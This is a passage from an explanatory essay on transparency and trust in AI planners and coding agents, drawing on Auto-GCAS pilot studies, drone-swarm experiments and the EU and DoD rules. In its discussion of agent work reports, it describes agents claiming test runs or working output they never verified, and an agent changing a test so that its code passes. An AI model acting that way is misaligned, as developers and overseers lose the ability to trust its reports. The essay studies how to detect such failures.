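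Links are also little help in checking claims of completeness. One participant in the checklist study could check individual facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly. If the agent never opened the page with the cheapest ticket, the log has no record of that page for the interface to link to.

### Marking outcomes that nobody checked

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that about a third of the claims they extracted described an outcome, such as a fixed bug. The log may show the edit meant to fix the bug, but the edit doesn't show that it worked. They suggest that an interface could mark an outcome claim if the log contains no action that verified it.

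The software would need a rule for what counts as verifying. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) offers a usable one. Once the work exists, the agent must actively obtain outside evidence about whether the work meets a requirement, for example by running a test, querying a service or inspecting a finished file. Writing that the code "looks correct" doesn't count. Under this rule, the interface would mark "I ran the tests" in the forecast example. It would also mark the report from the agent that only searched its test files, provided that the software read the commands themselves, because the six action types class both a search command and a test run as execute.

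In one *AgentSWE* case, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output, but it had never run the final version. The software should therefore count a test as verification only if the test ran after the last relevant edit.

A weak test is harder to detect than a missing one. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, an agent rebuilt a plugin, tested it with a simulated client and reported that it should start normally. The test ran and passed, but it never used the services the plugin would depend on. A simple rule would leave this claim unmarked. The interface would be more helpful if it also stated what the test covered, for example "started with a simulated client".

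A language model may be a poor choice for placing the marks. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, the model that judged claims accepted 37 of the 63 that the human checker rejected. Fixed rules would be safer for common actions like running tests or uploading code, though they would cover fewer claims. No experiment here shows how developers respond to such marks. They might become too confident and treat every unmarked claim as confirmed, as the green ticks in the checklist study may have made people too confident.

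### Showing the plan beside the log

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also propose showing which planned steps have a matching action in the log, and which actions were not in the plan. They did not test this either. With the report added, the display for the forecast task might look like this:

| Planned step | In the log? | In the report? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the forecast loader | Yes | No |
| Change it | Yes | Yes |
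| Run the tests | No | Yes |
| Fetch a live forecast | No | No |

The developer can see at once that the agent planned and reported a test run that is missing from the log. The last row is also useful because neither the report nor the log shows that the agent had meant to try a live forecast.

A real session would be much harder to display. Plans had a median of six steps and logs a median of 59 actions, so most actions would have no planned step to match. Highlighting all of them would make it hard to notice the edit to the test file, the one unplanned action in this example that the developer should look at. Because divergence alone did not predict later corrections, the display should probably prioritize missing checks and unexpected edits over departures from the plan in general.

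The log can also have gaps. Kim and colleagues warn that the hooks they use to record an agent's actions may miss some, and an entry marked as completed does not prove that the action had the intended effect. The missing test run could be a recording error, and the developer can find out most quickly whether the code works by running the tests.

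## Should transparency be a requirement?

The case for requiring transparency has three steps, and it starts from situations where developers cannot test whether an agent's work is sound. If they could always do so, nobody would need to see the agent's plan or reasons.

1. An operator should rely on a planner only as far as its reliability in the situation at hand warrants.
2. When failures are rare or show up late, past results don't reveal how much reliance is warranted.
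3. The operator must therefore be able to inspect the plan and the reasons for it.

Some arithmetic supports the point about rare failures. If a planner completes $n$ missions without failing, the highest failure rate $p$ that still fits this record, at 95 per cent confidence, is given by

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A hundred missions without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3 per cent. Ruling out rates above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such missions, and the result would apply to the next mission only if it resembled the earlier ones. Some failures also appear late. If a coding agent in Britain confuses local time with UTC in the wind-forecast loader, the code will work all winter, when the two are the same, and go wrong when the clocks change in March.

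The conclusion that transparency is needed doesn't quite follow, however. Tests run by someone other than the operator could supply the missing evidence. Inspecting an agent's stated reasons helps only if operators read them and they are true, and an agent's account of itself may be false. "Transparency is needed" can also mean that operators won't trust a planner without it, that their trust won't be calibrated without it, or that they can't use the planner safely without it, and the evidence for these claims differs.

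### Trusting a system on its record

People trust many things without being able to see how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists explained how it relieves pain. The best-studied military example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, on F-16 fighter jets. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, levels the wings, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot. Pilots can turn the system off.

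Before the Air Force fitted the system to the fleet, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. By the formula above, that rules out failure rates higher than about one in 560 under test conditions. Pilots still resisted the system fiercely, according to ASASI's air safety presentation *Distrust of Automation* (2021).

Researchers then followed F-16 pilots for three years. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarizes the results. The activation rate in the table appears to be the share of pilots who had experienced an automatic recovery.

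| Year | Surveyed | Interviewed | Trust | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) gives a slightly more positive account of the first year, when pilots generally received the system well. Lyons identifies performance as the main influence on trust in the second year. The tipping point was a video of the system saving a student pilot, which spread through the pilot community. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots since 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the total at 13.

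This is good evidence that a track record can build trust, but Auto-GCAS isn't completely opaque. Two chevrons on the pilot's head-up display move towards each other as the aircraft nears the point where the system will take over. Pilots liked the chevrons because they made the system predictable. Training also improved, and pilots got used to the recovery manoeuvre by triggering it themselves. Because several things changed at once, the study can't isolate the effect of the saves. The number of pilots taking part also fell each year, so some of the rise in trust may reflect who answered.

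Still, the chevrons show when the system will act, but not how it predicts the aircraft's path or why it will act at that moment. Pilots came to trust it with a little SAT level 3 information and almost none from level 2, so people can trust a system without seeing its reasoning.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) had earlier interviewed 15 test pilots for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* and found that the main influence on trust was the absence of false alarms. Auto-GCAS acts in the short period between the moment when pilots would no longer resent an automatic recovery and the last moment when one would still clear the ground. The designers called this period a nuisance budget, and they identified it by asking pilots to fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached their own comfort limit.

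The same researchers warn that the chevrons could make flying more dangerous. Pilots in combat might use them to judge how low they can fly, and so take risks the designers assumed nobody would take. The researchers don't report that any pilot did so, but accurate information about a safety system could encourage people to use up the safety margin.

### Reliability, transparency and drone swarms

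High trust in Auto-GCAS may be well calibrated because it does the same job every time, so operators can judge it by its record. That is harder to do with a planner that proposes a new plan for each mission.

*The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction* (Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, 2020) compared trust based on reliability with trust based on transparency. Thirty-two participants worked with a simulated swarm of drones whose reliability and transparency varied. Both kinds of trust were associated with higher reliance and faster responses. But participants rejected fewer of the swarm's bad recommendations when their trust was based on reliability, and more when it was based on transparency.

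In a companion paper, *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions* (2020), the same team had 32 people supervise drones that searched for targets and recommended whether to collect each one. The experimenters varied how often the recommendations were correct. When the swarm was more reliable, participants accepted more of its correct recommendations and rejected fewer of its incorrect ones. Trust accounted for part of the link between reliability and reliance.

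Two operators with the same score on a trust questionnaire could therefore differ in how well they catch mistakes, depending on what their trust is based on. This supports the claim that calibrated trust requires transparency, although the result for transparency is a correlation. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* (Eloy, Doherty and colleagues, 2022) describes transparency-based trust as increasing correct rejections, but more attentive people might have both made better use of the explanations and caught more errors.

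Hussein and colleagues conclude that transparency is a necessary design requirement when people have to take part in a swarm's decisions, especially when the swarm is highly reliable. "Necessary" is too strong for their findings or for those of Gegoff and colleagues. One reason for doubt is that transparency didn't help people reject wrong advice from Gegoff and colleagues' more reliable planner, though that result rests on few errors.

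A weaker version of the claim is easier to defend. To know how far to trust a particular plan, an operator needs some information about that plan or the conditions it depends on. This could be a full explanation or just a warning that the forecast is old.

### The case for tests, limits and undo

Critics of a transparency requirement can reply that safety shouldn't depend on an operator reading a screen. Independent testers have more time to examine a system than an operator does during a mission. A hard limit, such as software that rejects any route that would use a drone's fuel reserve, works even if nobody is watching. If an agent moves files to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them, a mistaken approval does less harm.

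Auto-GCAS supports this position. Earlier systems warned pilots but relied on them to respond. Lyons, Ho and colleagues explain that these systems were insufficient because they raised false alarms, pilots didn't always recognize the warning or fly the right escape manoeuvre, and an unconscious pilot couldn't respond at all. The designers of Auto-GCAS moved the decision to respond from the pilot to the system, but limited the system to a brief recovery when a crash is imminent.

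The laboratory results support the same conclusion for hazards that designers can foresee. In Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment, the extra explanation didn't lead people to reject more wrong plans. A correctly programmed limit will stop every plan that breaches the fuel reserve.

The main reply is that an operator cannot use any of these protections to check whether a plan serves their intent. Suppose the operator at the base wants to identify the vessel without alerting its crew. The planner, which has passed every test, sends a patrol boat that stays within its fuel and area limits and can be recalled at any time. The vessel's crew sees the boat coming. Nothing has malfunctioned, but the plan has defeated the purpose of the mission. Recalling the boat would have helped only if the operator had noticed the problem in time.

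Sometimes the operator will include secrecy as a constraint, and then the planner can enforce it. But people leave many of their priorities unstated, as Miller's football captain does, and often remember one only when they see a plan that violates it. This problem hardly arises with Auto-GCAS, because no pilot wants to hit the ground.

This reply justifies a narrower requirement than supporters of transparency might like. An operator can tell from the plan alone, without the planner's reasons, that a patrol boat is the wrong choice for a secret approach. Reasons become useful when the plan rests on a faulty assumption that the operator can check, such as one about the wind. Where the operator's judgement is the only protection against an error, the interface has to show the information that judgement depends on. For other errors, a test or limit may protect better, and a display that explains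 them may waste the operator's attention.

Trust also matters for safety because people turn off systems they don't trust. In the first year of the F-16 study, some units flew with Auto-GCAS switched off, so it could not protect their pilots, however well it had been tested. The chevrons may have made pilots more willing to leave it on.

### What existing rules require

The EU's AI Act is the broadest binding law on the subject. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough that the organisations using them (deployers) can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Much of the article concerns the written instructions, which must cover accuracy and known limitations, among other things.

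Article 14 requires a system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output. The article doesn't set a rate at which they must catch errors. An operator who knows about automation bias could still approve the plan based on the old forecast.

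Both articles apply only to high-risk systems. A planner that acts as a safety component in an electricity network would probably qualify, while an agent that edits ordinary business software usually would not. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't cover the planner at the base. The duties for high-risk systems have not yet begun to apply. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the new law postpones them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, such as machinery, that already have their own safety rules.

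The main rule for American weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It binds the department's organisations and requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The interface must be understandable to trained operators, give them feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. The directive also requires realistic testing. If a system can't complete an engagement in line with its operators' intentions, it must stop or request more input.

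That text may change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and yearly reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in July, and it is unclear whether the department has issued it since. A week after the memorandum, the US senator Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary how he would reduce the risks of any revision that shortened testing or limited operators' judgement.

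The operator's role may be changing as well. Revised American targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, envisions systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If operators move from approving plans to monitoring them, they will have the role for which van de Merwe and colleagues found the least clear evidence that transparency helps.

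The department has a stricter rule for software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Teams must treat AI-generated code as unverified input and review it about as rigorously as human-written code. A person must approve changes to functions that affect safety or security. Teams must also record which models and versions they used. Because reviewers must examine the code itself, the rule offers some protection even when an agent's summary is false.

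MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the American government, has published non-binding guidance. Its *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) groups general requirements into ten themes, including observability, predictability, directability and calibrated trust. For calibrated trust, the system should show its information sources, their credibility or uncertainty, and the limits of its effectiveness. In the base example, this would mean showing the age of the wind forecast.

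Unlike most lists of principles, the guide explains how to adapt its general requirements to a particular system. A design team interviews at least three to five experts in each role about their work, analyses the answers and writes requirements from them. McDermott and colleagues developed this method because designers of operational systems rarely used the plentiful existing guidance. A contract could bind a supplier to the resulting requirements.

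AI developers have published similar principles for their agents. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) includes transparency in agent behaviour, with the example of a coding agent that shows its planned actions as a live checklist. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) recommends making an agent's activity legible to its user. Both are voluntary, and neither sets a standard for how many errors a user should be able to catch. An agent that displayed a clear but inaccurate checklist could appear to follow both.

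### Turning transparency into a test

"The interface shall be transparent" is a poor requirement because a supplier can satisfy it with almost any screen that displays reasons. A testable version would specify what operators must be able to do with the interface. For the base-defence planner, it might be:

> Trained operators supervising eight vehicles and answering two radio calls a minute shall decide on each plan within 30 seconds, rejecting at least 80 per cent of planted wrong plans and accepting at least 90 per cent of sound ones.

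The figures are invented, and a real buyer would set them according to the harm each kind of mistake could do. The test includes an acceptance rate so that nobody can pass by rejecting every plan. Stating the workload as vehicles and radio calls lets another team repeat the test, which "under high workload" would not. The display with the fuller explanations in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment would fail, since participants accepted 91 per cent of right plans but rejected only 73 per cent of wrong ones.

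A supplier could pass without adding any explanation, for instance by having the software flag old forecasts. That is an advantage if the buyer cares about catching bad plans. A buyer who also wants operators to understand the planner, perhaps to help them investigate an accident, would need a separate requirement.

The number of planted wrong plans affects how strong a test's evidence is. If operators reject exactly 80 per cent of wrong plans in the long run, they would still reject 19 or more out of 20 about 7 per cent of the time by luck. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their true rate is above 80 per cent, they would have to reject all 20, or at least 87 out of 100. These calculations treat each decision as independent, so 100 decisions from only two or three people would be weaker evidence than 100 independent ones.

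Even a large test would probably overstate how well operators catch wrong plans in service, because it has to include a higher share of them than real work does. If a planner is wrong once in a thousand missions, operators would have to judge 100,000 plans to see 100 wrong ones, which would take about 556 hours at 20 seconds per plan. Testers will plant errors more often to save time, and operators who see an error every few minutes have more reason to look for errors than they would in service.

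Planting occasional wrong plans during routine work would give a more realistic figure. Airport X-ray software does something similar by inserting images of weapons into pictures of real bags. The delegation software would have to guarantee that no vehicle ever carried out a planted plan, and operators might still pay more attention than they would if every error were genuine.

Testers can also plant only the errors they think of. They would probably include an out-of-date forecast, but perhaps not an agent that changes a test so that its code passes. Participants learn the mission's purpose from the test script, so a plan that violates an unwritten priority is particularly hard to include. Testers should also score what the operator does after rejecting a plan, since the replacement may be wrong too.

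If operators only monitor a mission, testers would have to measure how quickly the operators notice a problem. Test results for language-model agents also go out of date quickly, because a new model may make different mistakes and describe them more persuasively, even if the screen looks the same. The Pentagon's record of models and versions would at least show when operators are using an agent that nobody has tested with them.
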